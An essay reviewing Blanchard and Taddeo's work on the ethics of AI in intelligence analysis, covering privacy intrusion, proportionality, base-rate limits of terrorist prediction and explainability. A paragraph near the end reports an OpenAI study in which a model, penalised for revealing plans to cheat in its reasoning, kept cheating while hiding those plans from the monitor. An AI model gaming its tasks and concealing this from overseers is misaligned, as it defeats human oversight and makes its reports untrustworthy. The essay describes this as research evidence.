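# Blanchard and Taddeo on the ethics of AI in intelligence analysis

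## The 2023 review and how AI is used in intelligence analysis

Augmented intelligence analysis is the use of AI to help human analysts process and interpret data, without replacing them. A program might transcribe intercepted calls or pick out vehicles in satellite pictures, and an analyst then works from the output. Agencies want such tools because digital communication has given them more material than their staff can read. The tools raise ethical questions because much of that material concerns private people, and because governments act on analysts' conclusions, sometimes with force.

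In April 2023, Blanchard and Taddeo published *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence for Intelligence Analysis* in the journal *Digital Society*. They reviewed what scholars and agencies had written about the subject and sorted the ethical problems into five sets: intrusion; explainability and accountability; bias; authoritarianism and political security; and collaboration and classification.

Alexander Blanchard wrote the paper at the Alan Turing Institute in London, the UK's national institute for data science and AI. Mariarosaria Taddeo worked both there and at the Oxford Internet Institute, where she is Professor of Digital Ethics and Defence Technologies (Taddeo and Sutcliffe, *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, 2025). Both held an ethics fellowship at the Turing funded by the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), the research laboratory of the UK Ministry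 of Defence. The paper carries a disclaimer that it is an overview of research sponsored by the ministry and should not be taken for the ministry's views or policy. Dstl published its own general guidance, *Human-centred ways of working with AI in intelligence analysis*, in July 2023. According to the Oxford Internet Institute's podcast *How Can AI Be Deployed Ethically in the Defence Sector?* (March 2025), Taddeo also sits on the ministry's AI ethics panel.

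This fits Blanchard and Taddeo's starting point, though it doesn't make their arguments wrong. They write that the potential of AI for intelligence agencies "must be leveraged", and they ask how to do that within the limits of a liberal democracy. They leave room for refusing AI in a particular task, but they don't make the case against using it in intelligence work altogether.

### From data to intelligence

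A counterintelligence analyst who writes under the pen name William Martin describes intelligence as a kind of delegation. Policymakers cannot sit in on another country's deliberations or watch an enemy's missiles for themselves, so, as Martin, in *AI and Expertise*, puts it, they hand over their senses and their sense-making to an agency. Agencies usually model this work as a cycle. The labels vary from one agency to the next, and Blanchard and Taddeo settle on six steps:

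1. Direction: a decision-maker sets priorities, usually as part of a threat assessment.
2. Collection: the agency plans which sources and methods to use, and what it needs from other agencies.
3. Processing: staff or software extract information from the collected data, which includes labelling and curating it.
4. Analysis: analysts judge how relevant the processed material is to the priorities and combine it with other data to find patterns.
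5. Dissemination: the agency marks the finished intelligence by priority and passes it on.
6. Feedback: decision-makers respond, and their response changes the direction.

The review covers steps three to five, mainly step four, where Blanchard and Taddeo found little existing advice on the use of AI. They admit that the boundary is loose, since an agency that does not know where its data came from will label the data badly, which then spoils the analysis. Two of the six recommendations concern direction and collection, which are outside this range.

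Data, information and intelligence have separate meanings here. Data are unprocessed. Information is meaningful data that someone has extracted, ordered and checked. Intelligence is information that analysts have combined and refined to support a decision. A satellite study by Marcum, Davis and colleagues (2017), *Rapid broad area search and detection of Chinese surface-to-air missile sites*, offers an example. The pixels in a satellite image of the Chinese coast are data, and the confirmed coordinates of a missile site are information. The team also noticed that one newly found site faced Taiwan and judged that it very likely held long-range missiles to defend the airspace over the Taiwan Strait. That judgement is close to intelligence because a military planner could use it. When someone feeds information into an AI system, the information becomes data again for that system, so a mistake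 in one program's output can become part of the next program's input.

### Three uses

Blanchard and Taddeo rely on Babuta, Oswald and Janjeva's *Artificial Intelligence and UK National Security* (2020) for their account of what AI does in this cycle. The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence think tank in London, published the report, and GCHQ, the UK's signals intelligence agency, commissioned it. Its findings come mainly from confidential interviews and focus groups across the UK's national security community, and the RUSI team omitted or sanitised some content in consultation with its partners. The report mostly describes how agencies could plausibly use AI and is not an inventory of systems in service.

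Cognitive automation, the first use, means having machines do the listening, reading and looking. Software can turn intercepted speech into searchable text, translate it, identify the speaker, or attribute an anonymous document to its writer by style. It can also match faces in video, or condense hours of footage into the frames where something changes. Babuta and colleagues mention a project for the US military that aims to alert an operator when, for example, somebody plants an explosive device by a road. They also note that a classifier can shield analysts from footage of violence or sexual abuse. Blanchard and Taddeo add language models that summarise and translate documents, and a conversational agent that Dstl researchers built to answer routine queries in criminal investigations.

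A second group of tools filters, flags and triages data. These tools matter most for bulk data, which consists of large datasets mostly about people of no intelligence interest. Babuta and colleagues describe how GCHQ handled bulk interception as of 2016. The agency first chose bearers (the links that carry communications traffic) that were likely to yield something of value. Automated filters then discarded the least promising traffic. Queries followed, some about a single target and others combining several criteria, and analysts judged which results to open. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO), which oversees the use of surveillance powers in the UK, was confident that analysts never reviewed most of what the agencies collected in bulk. AI would be used in the filtering and querying stages, where it could find links between datasets that people would not have time to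 look for.

Behavioural analytics goes further, because it produces judgements about people. Babuta and colleagues define it as applying complex algorithms to data about individuals to gain insights or predict their behaviour. An agency might use it to spot an employee who is about to leak secrets, anticipate threats to a politician, or find someone a recruiter could persuade to become a source. British interest grew after the 2017 attacks in London and Manchester, when MI5 and counterterrorism police called for a "step change" in their use of data. Babuta and colleagues distinguish sharply between flagging a document for a person to read and scoring a person as suspicious, and they are much more hopeful about flagging documents. Neither they nor Blanchard and Taddeo expect AI to predict which individual will turn to terrorism.

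The RUSI team found no case among these uses where AI could replace human judgement. Their finding applied to the technology of early 2020, when their example of rapid progress in language models was GPT-2.

### The missile-site search

The most concrete example in the review is the satellite study by Marcum and colleagues. According to Blanchard and Taddeo, a neural network searched imagery of 35,000 square miles of south-eastern China for surface-to-air missile sites, matching human analysts' 90% accuracy and working eighty times faster. That speed is attractive to agencies because they have so much imagery to examine. The director of the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency had estimated that going through the next twenty years of imagery by hand would take eight million analysts. However, Blanchard and Taddeo's summary omits the fact that the network did not do the search alone.

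The team, at the University of Missouri, had only 94 pictures of Chinese missile sites to train on, all from outside the search area. They shifted, flipped and rotated these to make almost 900,000 training images, and did the same with pictures of nearby places that had no site. They cut the search area into about 19.7 million overlapping squares, each 256 metres across. The network scored every square, and about 9,300 passed a confidence threshold of 99%. A clustering program merged neighbouring hits into roughly 2,100 candidate locations and ranked them. Finally, a person went down the list and accepted or rejected each one.

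Four novices, who had never analysed satellite imagery, finished the list in 42 minutes on average. For comparison, three students with several hundred hours of imagery experience, though none with missile sites, searched by eye. They needed about 57 hours for the same amount of land, 81 times as long. The "90%" is an F1 score, which penalises both misses and false alarms:

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

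TP is the number of sites a searcher found, FP the number of false alarms and FN the number of sites missed. The area held 16 sites, so a novice who found 15 and raised one false alarm scored 30/32, or about 94%. The novices averaged 89.9% and the unaided students 90.0%.

People with a machine's shortlist did as well as more experienced people without one. This result suits a paper on augmented analysis better than the summary's comparison of human against machine. The experiment was small, though. It had 16 sites, so a single miss changes the detection rate by six percentage points, and one novice found only 11. None of the people compared was a professional imagery analyst. The 42 minutes also exclude about 13 hours of image processing by the network. With those hours included, the search is roughly four times faster, not 81 times. The 81-fold figure is still the relevant one for an agency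 that is short of analysts but not of computers.

One failure in the study deserves more attention than the speed. Everyone who worked from the list missed the same site, including two experienced reviewers who otherwise made no errors. The network had detected the site with 99.999% confidence, but the clustering program discarded it as an isolated hit, so the reviewers never saw it. Someone checking a shortlist can remove false alarms but has no way of noticing what the software left off.

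Two members of the team soon worked on a successor that combines detections of a site's component parts (Cannaday, Davis and colleagues, 2020, *Broad Area Search and Detection of Surface-to-Air Missile Sites Using Spatial Fusion*). The Ministry of Defence's *The Defence AI Playbook* (2024) includes case studies on object detection in satellite imagery and on large language models. Discussion has since centred on generative AI. In *Software-Defined Intelligence*, Schlickenmaier, a former senior CIA analyst, writes that US agencies risk becoming obsolete unless they change how they work. The CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, said that a risk-free approach to new technology "doesn't exist" (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI*). Adoption has still been uneven. On the Oxford podcast, the retired British general Sir Chris Deverell said that hardly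 any AI had reached the core programme of European defence.

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated across the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. The military began to act on it. The report was false, and AI had played a part in it, according to the sources for *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026). This is a single news story based on what people told reporters, so it is weak evidence of how often such errors happen, but it gives an idea of the stakes when one gets past the analysis step.

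### Method and limits

Blanchard and Taddeo call their paper a qualitative systematic review, which looks for themes across a literature rather than pooling results. They searched the academic databases Google Scholar and Scopus for "the ethics of artificial intelligence for" followed by "augmented intelligence analysis", "intelligence analysis", "data collection" or "national security". They selected 153 articles by hand from the results. Removing duplicates left 131, and they drew on 87 of these for the themes. They also used policy papers from intelligence organisations in the Five Eyes countries (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US, which share intelligence), texts from a few non-governmental bodies and key works from their own collections.

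Another researcher could rerun the searches but would struggle to repeat the selection. Blanchard and Taddeo do not explain why 44 of the 131 texts contributed nothing to the themes, and they do not count how many articles support each theme. The five sets of problems are therefore best read as two informed people's way of organising the literature. The method cannot show that the list is complete or which problem is most serious.

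Blanchard and Taddeo acknowledge other limits. Agencies keep their uses of AI secret, so the paper relies on public material such as defence contracts. The literature on AI in the analysis step is small and mostly concerns the United States. They defend relying on it partly on the ground that the country's partners often follow its lead. To fill the gaps, they borrow from work on the ethics of data collection and on predictive policing, the use of algorithms to forecast crime or reoffending, but they warn that the lessons of policing may not apply to defence intelligence. This last limit seems the most important, because much of the review argues by analogy that agencies should expect problems that have appeared in neighbouring fields where similar tools are used. Such analogies help identify what to check, but they are weak evidence that any agency has the problem. The review also sets aside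 automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, and other questions about how people and machines work together.

### The book chapter

Taddeo (2024) returned to the subject in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, a book on intelligence analysis, cyber warfare and autonomous weapons that Oxford University Press published in December 2024. She divides military uses of AI into sustainment and support, adversarial uses without physical force, and adversarial uses with it, and argues that the ethical risks grow as a system comes closer to the use of force. Intelligence analysis is her example of sustainment and support, the mildest class, and she discusses it in chapter 3, *Sustainment and Support Uses of AI in Defence*.

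Reviewing *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* for Modern Diplomacy, Iraj Abid counts four concerns in that chapter, where the 2023 paper had five. Abid lists intrusion, explainability and accountability, bias, and a drift towards authoritarianism, but not collaboration and classification. If Taddeo did drop that last heading, it may be because she and Blanchard had already described the problem as more cultural than ethical. Her core position has not changed. By Abid's account, she still holds that AI is "not fit for every task" and wants agencies to tie each use to a purpose, keep the power to override the AI and place it under institutional control.

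Her classification of intelligence analysis as a support function is easier to question. It makes sense for a tool that translates documents, but analysis also produced the false report about the Chinese ship, which led the US military to prepare to act.

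## When machine processing of personal data is an intrusion

An agency can use AI to sort bulk data that no analyst ever reads. Scholars disagree about whether this is an intrusion, meaning an interference with a person's private life through the collection, storage, processing or reading of their data. If only reading does real harm, AI protects privacy, because a good filter leaves less for people to read. If collection and filtering also do harm, replacing the analyst with a program may reduce the harm only slightly or even increase it.

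### Potential and actual intrusion

In *Principled Spying* (2018), David Omand, a former director of GCHQ, and the intelligence scholar Mark Phythian take the more relaxed view that collecting data creates only a potential intrusion. They hold that it becomes actual when someone analyses the data and exploits them for information. If a computer filters out innocent people's messages, no analyst sees them and the senders never find out, they think the potential for harm is "negligible". On this view, the level of intrusion depends largely on how well the algorithms discard unwanted material.

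Paul Bernal (2016) argues instead that intrusion begins with collection and continues through storage and processing. Ronja Kniep (2019) adds that if automated collection and storage already intrude, algorithmic analysis must deepen the intrusion. David Anderson, then the UK's Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation, described the legal position similarly in the *Bulk Powers Review* (2016). In the passage Blanchard and Taddeo quote, he finds "interference" when agencies collect, store and filter material, even if no human intervenes.

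Blanchard and Taddeo's footnote on this point confuses the European Convention on Human Rights with the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. The Human Rights Act 1998 gives effect to the Convention, whose Article 8 protects private and family life, home and correspondence. The footnote instead names Article 8 of the Charter, which covers personal data and stopped being part of UK law after Brexit.

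Article 8 of the Convention is a qualified right, so an interference can be lawful. Both camps can therefore be partly right, as a British case on facial recognition illustrates. In *Privacy Intrusion and National Security in the Age of AI*, Janjeva, Calder and Oswald (2023) discuss Ed Bridges's challenge to South Wales Police, whose cameras had scanned his face in public. In 2020 the Court of Appeal judged the impact on him negligible, but one police lawyer told Janjeva and colleagues that the judges had still accepted that "it is there". So a machine scan can be an interference, but a very minor one. However, the police system automatically deleted faces that matched nobody on its list. The comparison with Bridges is much weaker for an agency that stores a dataset for years, because it can search the data again for other reasons.

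Blanchard and Taddeo give two reasons for rejecting "negligible". One is that Omand and Phythian count only harm to individuals, while surveillance can also harm marginalised groups and the institutions that people rely on for fair treatment. That seems right, but Blanchard and Taddeo don't explain how collecting data that nobody sees would cause such harm. Training a model on the unread data could do so. If the model then flags one community more than others, that community is harmed even though no analyst opened most of its members' files. Surveillance could also do harm by making people who suspect it careful about what they say and whom they meet. Omand and Phythian rule this out by assuming that people don't know about the surveillance. That has been hard to assume since 2013, when Edward Snowden leaked details of bulk collection by American and British agencies.

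The other reason is that the harm from collecting large datasets does not depend on the subject's knowing about it. *Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance* (2025) describes how European authorities run airline booking records through software to choose passengers for further scrutiny, generally without the passengers' knowledge. Someone the software picks out by mistake is worse off whether or not they know. But officials do look at that passenger's record, so Omand and Phythian could call this an actual intrusion too. Their central case is the person whose data the machine discards. If "discard" means that the software deletes the data at once, "negligible" is a fair description. But if the agency keeps the data, a later analyst, a less scrupulous government or a thief could still open them.

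Arguably, a machine can also intrude more than a human reader. Janjeva and colleagues describe a dispute over communications data, the records of who contacted whom, when and from where. Some people regard analysing these records as less intrusive than reading messages. Others reply that inferences from the records, combined with other techniques, may reveal just as much as the messages.

The British public does not seem to share Omand and Phythian's confidence in machines. In *UK Public Attitudes to National Security Data Processing*, a report for the Alan Turing Institute, Powell, Oswald and Janjeva (2025) found that people did not see automated processing as inherently less intrusive than human processing. They cared about accuracy and fairness as much as privacy. Support for national security data processing was strong overall, but weaker among young and vulnerable adults and for uses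 outside live operations.

The evidence came from a 33-person citizens' panel and an online poll. According to Savanta's *Perceptions of Automated Data Sharing for National Security* (2025), the firm polled 3,035 UK adults in late 2024 and weighted the answers to represent the population. It also polled a separate sample of 519 people aged 18 to 24. Computer Weekly's *AI in national security raises proportionality and privacy concerns* reports that 61% of respondents said they understood the agencies' work only "slightly" or "not at all", so their views on particular techniques are probably not very settled. A poll also can't establish what intrusion is, but this one suggests that an agency would have trouble reassuring the public by saying that only a computer had looked at their data. Some of the government lawyers whom Janjeva and colleagues interviewed were much more confident that automation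 reduces intrusion.

### Data creep

Even if each machine-read file did little harm, AI might lead agencies to collect many more files. Blanchard and Taddeo call this data creep. An agency that can process more data than its staff can read has a reason to gather more, and AI also needs plenty of data to work well. They quote GCHQ's admission that AI performs poorly on broad problems when it has too little data to learn from.

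This prediction is based on incentives, and Blanchard and Taddeo have no figures comparing collection before and after an agency adopted AI. Others close to the subject expect the same pressure. In *Artificial Intelligence Prediction and Counterterrorism*, a paper for the think tank Chatham House, McKendrick (2019) warns that the ability to expand surveillance may prove an "irresistible draw". Sir Brian Leveson, the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, said at the launch of the Turing survey that AI could let investigations cover far more people, according to Computer Weekly.

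The pressure to collect more data probably varies by tool. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on text from the open web, so an agency could build a summarising tool without intercepting more calls. The missile-site network needed satellite pictures but no personal data. Tools that model human behaviour are more worrying because their developers need data about ordinary people's lives. AI could also reduce collection if an agency used it to select a smaller, more relevant set of data at the start.

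Janjeva and colleagues suggest that an organisation count its automated systems each year, measure the growth in the data they process and map which systems feed into others. Overseers could then see whether data creep was happening.

### The four-part test

Blanchard and Taddeo don't think that an intrusion is wrong in itself. They ask whether it is justified, necessary and proportionate, and for this they turn to the UK Supreme Court's test for limiting a fundamental right. The court set it out in *Bank Mellat v HM Treasury* (2013), a case about an order that shut an Iranian bank out of the British financial market. Judges work through four questions:

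1. Is the objective important enough to justify limiting a fundamental right?
2. Is the measure rationally connected to the objective?
3. Could a less intrusive measure achieve the objective?
4. Does the measure strike a fair balance between the individual's rights and the community's interests?

Janjeva and colleagues found that practitioners sometimes use "necessity" to mean that the objective is important, and sometimes to mean that no less intrusive measure is available. The European Court of Human Rights requires a "pressing social need", so usefulness alone is not enough. The four questions in *Bank Mellat* make it easier to see where people disagree, but don't remove the disagreement. Lord Reed and Lord Sumption differed over the last two in that case.

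In Blanchard and Taddeo's account, McKendrick argues that predictive counterterrorism fails this test in two ways. It is "inherently disproportionate" because most of the data would come from people of no intelligence interest, which makes it surveillance of the whole population. It also fails the necessity requirement because nobody can show a clear causal link between blanket data retention and a specific legitimate objective.

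This makes McKendrick sound more hostile than she is. She raises disproportionality as a concern about predictive AI, but her paper argues overall that using AI in counterterrorism is "not inherently wrong". She thinks good prediction under good regulation might even spare most people from closer monitoring.

The two objections still deserve an answer. Preventing terrorist attacks is clearly important enough to pass the first question, but a measure must still pass the others. *New Data Security Requirements and the Proceduralization of Mass Surveillance Law* (2025) recounts how the EU's Court of Justice, ruling on a data retention directive, held that the fight against terrorism did not in itself make the retention necessary. Blanchard and Taddeo place McKendrick's point about causation under necessity, but it fits best under rational connection. Whether a programme passes that test depends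 on whether its predictions work.

### Predicting individual terrorists

Blanchard and Taddeo found no AI model that had successfully predicted terrorist activity by a particular person. Terrorist attacks are rare, so developers have few past cases to train on, and those cases don't share a consistent profile. A House of Lords committee also reported in 2022 that vendors of predictive tools were exaggerating their products' abilities for commercial advantage, and that a tool may be less accurate in real use than in the vendor's evaluation.

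Blanchard and Taddeo use PredictifyMe as a cautionary example. The start-up partnered with the United Nations in 2015 to assess how well schools in Pakistan were prepared for terrorism. It claimed that its model predicted suicide attacks with 72% accuracy from 170 data points, but nobody could verify this, and the company soon collapsed. The case is good evidence that companies can market predictive models with unverified claims, but it says less about finding terrorists, because the model forecast attacks and did not identify people. The 72% figure also means little without a definition of accuracy, since a model that predicted "no attack" every day would be right on almost every day in most places.

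Even an excellent test would run into the problem of base rates, meaning how common the thing sought is in the population. The share of flagged people who really are plotters is

$$\frac{sP}{sP + f(N-P)}$$

where N is the number of people screened, P the number of plotters among them, s the share of plotters the test catches and f the share of innocent people it wrongly flags. Take an invented country with 50 million adults and 500 plotters, and a test that catches 99% of plotters and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It finds 495 plotters and raises about 500,000 false alarms, so roughly one flag in a thousand is right. For half the flags to be right, the test could wrongly flag only about one innocent person in 100,000.

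McKendrick describes a real program with an error rate not far from that. SKYNET, a US National Security Agency program known from leaked documents, reportedly searched the phone records of 55 million people in Pakistan for terrorist couriers. It wrongly flagged 0.008% of people, at a setting that caught only half of the known couriers. McKendrick estimates about 15,000 false alarms, assuming the program was applied to Pakistan's whole population of nearly 200 million. The same rate gives about 4,400 among the 55 million phone users.

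The table applies SKYNET's reported rates to the invented country. It also shows the first test on a much smaller pool, such as people an agency has investigated before. The numbers of people and plotters are illustrative.

| Screening | People screened | Plotters among them | Plotters flagged | Others flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole population, 99% caught, 1% wrongly flagged | 50 million | 500 | 495 | about 500,000 | 0.1% |
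| Whole population, SKYNET's reported rates | 50 million | 500 | 250 | about 4,000 | 6% |
| Earlier suspects, 99% caught, 1% wrongly flagged | 20,000 | 20 | about 20 | about 200 | 9% |

McKendrick notes that before the 2017 Manchester bombing, an experimental algorithm had marked the bomber as worth a closer look. MI5 had investigated him before and closed the case, so he was already in its records. This suggests that AI is more likely to succeed at ranking people an agency already has some reason to suspect than at finding terrorists in a whole population. It doesn't refute Blanchard and Taddeo, since marking a man for review is much less than predicting his attack, and the attack happened anyway.

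The action taken after a flag matters too. If only 6% of the people on a list were flagged correctly, the list might be a reasonable place to start discreet checks, but it would be a terrible basis for arrests, let alone air strikes.

### Alternatives and fair balance

Whole-population prediction therefore looks weak on rational connection. On the third question, the obvious less intrusive method is to work outwards from known suspects and plots. This affects far fewer people but may miss a plotter with no link to those suspects or plots.

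Anderson's review is the best evidence that agencies sometimes need bulk data for such cases. He concluded that bulk interception was of "vital utility" and that alternatives fell short. The UK government welcomed the report and cited a kidnapping in Afghanistan in which Anderson found that the hostages would very probably have died without bulk interception. The campaign group Liberty objected that Anderson had assessed usefulness and had not proved necessity, Just Security reported. Liberty's distinction is sound, but Anderson did examine whether other means could have been as effective, which is much of what the third question requires. His evidence supports having bulk data to search, but it doesn't show that a model can use the data to predict who will become a terrorist.

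The fair-balance ruling in *Bridges* counts against the claim that population-wide screening is inherently disproportionate. The Court of Appeal refused to add up many tiny impacts, writing that the balance was "not a question of simple multiplication". Critics reply that this ignores the effect of placing a whole population under surveillance. Bridges had complained only about the impact on himself, so the case is a weak guide to national programmes. Parliament gave bulk personal datasets special treatment in the Investigatory Powers Act 2016 because most of the people in them are of no intelligence interest.

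The number of false alarms may be a better argument than the number of people scanned. Half a million wrongly flagged people would face some form of follow-up, which is a much heavier burden than a passing camera scan.

### Choosing data before collection

Blanchard and Taddeo's remedy is purpose-oriented collection. Before collecting any data, an agency would assess how likely each type is to reveal something relevant to a stated purpose. If two types would serve about equally well, it would choose the one that erodes privacy less. Agencies now judge relevance mainly during analysis, when they already have the data. Making that judgement before collection should limit data creep, because an agency could no longer gather data just to make its AI work better.

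This is straightforward when an agency is pursuing a named suspect. It is much harder when the agency is looking for threats it doesn't yet know about, since it often can't tell what a dataset is worth until someone has searched it. Blanchard and Taddeo do not address this difficulty, though their wording partly resolves it by requiring an assessment of types of data rather than of each record. An agency could argue that traffic on a particular international link is likely to include messages from a hostile group, and then collect in bulk from that link. The recommendation would still apply, but it would permit a good deal of bulk collection.

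A check before collection is therefore not enough. The Investigatory Powers Act also requires staff to select intercepted material for examination only when doing so is necessary and proportionate "in all the circumstances". Janjeva and colleagues read this as a duty to reassess each time, whether a person or a program examines the material. These later checks matter most in searches for unknown threats, where the first assessment is mostly guesswork.

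Janjeva and colleagues point out that an agency may need to intrude now, by collecting and keeping training data, to build a filter that reduces intrusion later. Blanchard and Taddeo's rule against collecting data for the sake of the AI seems to forbid this. A sensible exception would require the agency to show afterwards that the filter had reduced intrusion as promised, which Janjeva and colleagues also recommend.

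### Grading the intrusion

If machine processing can be anything from trivial to serious, agencies need some way of telling how serious a given case is. Janjeva and colleagues drew up a framework for this at the Turing Institute, based on legal research, earlier work by IPCO's Technology Advisory Panel, and interviews and focus groups with 14 officials, police staff and lawyers. It consists of questions under six headings:

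- **Datasets:** how sensitive and detailed they are, and whether synthetic data or a smaller volume would do.
- **Results:** how accurate they are, who receives them, and whether they will lead to more collection.
- **Human inspection:** when a person checks the output, and whether the volume is small enough to check properly.
- **Tool design:** what biases and uncertainties the method has, and how much control users have over its thresholds.
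- **Data management:** who has access, and when the agency deletes the data.
- **Timelines and resources:** how urgent and grave the threat is, and whether the tool can deliver in time.

The questions don't produce a score. Several interviewees feared that numbers would create false confidence, and it is hard to say what would make one programme a "30% infringement" and another 31%. The drawback is that two people can answer every question honestly and still disagree about whether to go ahead. But the framework should be good at exposing badly designed proposals. For example, someone planning the 50-million-person screening would have to explain who would inspect half a million flags.

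Parliament has introduced its own, cruder grading. Under the 2016 Act, agencies needed a warrant from a minister, approved by a senior judge called a Judicial Commissioner, to keep and examine bulk personal datasets. The Investigatory Powers (Amendment) Act 2024 created a lighter procedure for datasets in which people have "low or no reasonable expectation of privacy". The head of an agency can authorise these if a Judicial Commissioner approves the authorisation or has already approved the category of data. The 2024 Act also extended ordinary bulk dataset warrants from six months to twelve and introduced a warrant for examining datasets that other organisations hold.

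AI software can combine several harmless datasets into a revealing picture of someone. Assessing each dataset alone is therefore a less reliable way to justify lighter rules for public records. Janjeva and colleagues had recommended monitoring this kind of cumulative intrusion.

Bellaby (2026), in *Developing an ethical framework for intelligence-AI*, proposes limits on harm modelled on anticipatory self-defence, the idea that people may act against an attack before it comes. An agency would be allowed to do more harm to privacy and autonomy when the threat is larger and nearer, the evidence is better, and the target is more responsible for the threat. In a companion article in *AI & Society*, Bellaby applies the scheme to the intelligence cycle and argues that intrusion intensifies from collection to analysis as agencies profile people and make predictions about them.

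The scheme works well for a suspect about whom an agency already has evidence, but badly for bulk searches. Nearly everyone in a bulk dataset bears no responsibility for any threat, and an agency searching for unknown plots has little evidence of how large or imminent they are. Applied strictly, Bellaby's scale would allow only very mild intrusion at that stage, which brings back the question of how intrusive it is for a machine to process the data of someone nobody suspects.

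## Whether analysts can understand and rely on the output

Analysts have to be able to defend the judgements they give to decision-makers. This is harder with a black-box model, because people cannot follow how it gets from input to output. Suppose a minister asks why an agency thinks a man is helping a hostile state. The analyst can point to intercepts, bank transfers and photographs, and the minister can question each of them. The minister cannot question a risk score of 0.93 in the same way. In a 2019 report that Blanchard and Taddeo cite, Mitchell and colleagues wanted analysts to trust their tools enough to "stand behind their assessments even when powerful people may disagree".

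A black-box model can also reach correct answers by a faulty method. Bellaby (2024), in *The ethical problems of ‘intelligence–AI’*, describes a program that was meant to spot curtains in pictures but did so by detecting beds instead of windows. This worked on the training pictures because most of those with curtains showed bedrooms, but it would presumably fail on a picture of a kitchen with curtains. Someone who sees only the program's answers is unlikely to notice the problem until it causes a mistake.

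### Three skills

Vogel, Reid and colleagues interviewed intelligence analysts for *The impact of AI on intelligence analysis* (2021). Blanchard and Taddeo take from their work the point that explainability depends on the analyst's knowledge as well as on the software. A programmer may understand a model's blind spots while the analyst using it has no idea that they exist. Vogel and colleagues think analysts need to be able to:

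1. make productive use of assessments that an algorithm has produced;
2. recognise the limits of the data and of how the software handles them;
3. find other sources to cover the software's blind spots.

In the missile-site search, the novices used the shortlist well, but they all missed the site that the clustering program had discarded. To find it, someone would have had to know that the program discarded isolated hits, and then check those hits or another source, such as radar signals.

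Fischer, Miller and colleagues, who worked with criminal investigators, add in *Promoting Ethical Awareness in Communication Analysis* (2022) that an expert may be able to explain a system that remains opaque to analysts. Vogel wants agencies to consider human factors before anyone designs the tools (*Artificial Intelligence and Intelligence Analysis*, 2026).

This checking uses up some of the time AI was supposed to save. Blanchard and Taddeo reply that third parties can do much of it, for instance through ethics-based auditing. An outside auditor can test a model in advance, but can't judge whether its output makes sense in a live case.

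### Interpretable models

Blanchard and Taddeo recommend interpretable models, which are simple enough that their actual computation serves as their explanation. They cite the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019) to answer the usual objection that simple models are less accurate, and that accuracy matters more when lives are at stake. Rudin argues that a simple model often performs about as well as a deep neural network when the data are structured and properly prepared, and their features mean something to people. She adds that the simple model's explanation is "faithful to what the model actually computes", whereas an explanation added to a black box afterwards is an approximation that may be wrong.

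Logistic regression, one of Rudin's examples of a simple model, adds up weighted features and turns the total into a probability:

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w_0 + w_1x_1 + \dots + w_kx_k)}}$$

Each x is a feature, such as the number of files an employee downloaded at night, and each w is that feature's weight. If the model flags someone as a possible leaker, an analyst can see which features raised the score and by how much. The analyst may also know that the employee works night shifts.

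This does not work for a satellite picture, where the features are the brightness values of thousands of pixels and a weight on one pixel means nothing to anybody. Sound and free text pose similar problems. Rudin's claim, as Blanchard and Taddeo quote it, is about structured data. Yet they apply the recommendation to the processing step of the intelligence cycle, where it fits worst because much of the software transcribes speech, translates documents or searches images.

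The case for interpretable models is much stronger for behavioural analytics than for tasks such as transcription. Phone records, travel bookings and access logs are structured data, and an unexplained mistake does more harm when the output is a judgement about a person. An agency could reasonably let a black-box model transcribe a call, since an analyst can replay the recording, but insist on an interpretable model for deciding which callers deserve attention.

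Rudin's argument does not cover language models. Even BERT, an early Google model that Bellaby mentions, has 110 million parameters, and reading them would not reveal its logic. Analysts also have to worry about models guessing. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that standard training and tests reward a model for guessing when it doesn't know, much as an exam with no penalty for wrong answers rewards a student. If two models each answer 60 out of 100 questions correctly, but one guesses wrongly on 60% of the rest and the other on 5%, the first gives 24 wrong answers and the second gives two. An agency would want to know these rates before choosing a model, though a test of factual knowledge may be a poor guide to how a model handles intercepts.

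Asking the model to explain its reasoning is an unreliable fix. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model on coding tasks and penalised it when its written reasoning revealed a plan to cheat. With enough of this training, the model stopped revealing such plans but still often cheated. The experiment shows that written reasoning can look cleaner without a matching improvement in behaviour, though it doesn't show that a model's reasoning is usually misleading.

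### A checklist for AI output

Analysts who can't follow a model's computation can still check its output against the evidence. US agencies already have rules for judging human analysis in Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), which grew out of a law Congress passed after the faulty 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes. The directive's nine tradecraft standards require analysts, among other things, to describe the quality of their sources, express uncertainty, separate evidence from assumptions and judgements, and consider alternatives.

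In *Multisource AI Scorecard Table for System Evaluation*, Blasch, Sung and Nguyen (2021) turned the nine standards into a checklist that scores AI systems from 0 to 3 on each. They tried it on three tools as notional examples. A program that matched chat messages to objects in surveillance video got 0 for alternatives because it offered none. They thought this acceptable for real-time work.

A high score in Blanchard and Taddeo's scheme may mean only that the software has a certain feature. Their most successful example, a data-fusion tool called WATCHMAN, got full marks for alternatives because it "provides top 20 assessments" and for logical argument because it uses Bayesian methods. But an analyst can't learn from a list of 20 results why the first is more likely than the second, and a program can apply Bayesian methods to bad data.

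McMahon (2024), a senior US intelligence analyst, sets more demanding requirements for generative AI in *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI*. The paper applies two of the standards to an invented surveillance report about a driver. The AI tool should report that the driver went through red lights and the wrong way up a one-way street, and cite the original. It may then suggest that the driver was trying to shake off surveillance, but must mark this as an interpretation and cite a source for it. If a later report shows that somebody else was driving, the tool should revise its conclusion. It should also offer a plausible alternative and explain why the evidence for it is weaker.

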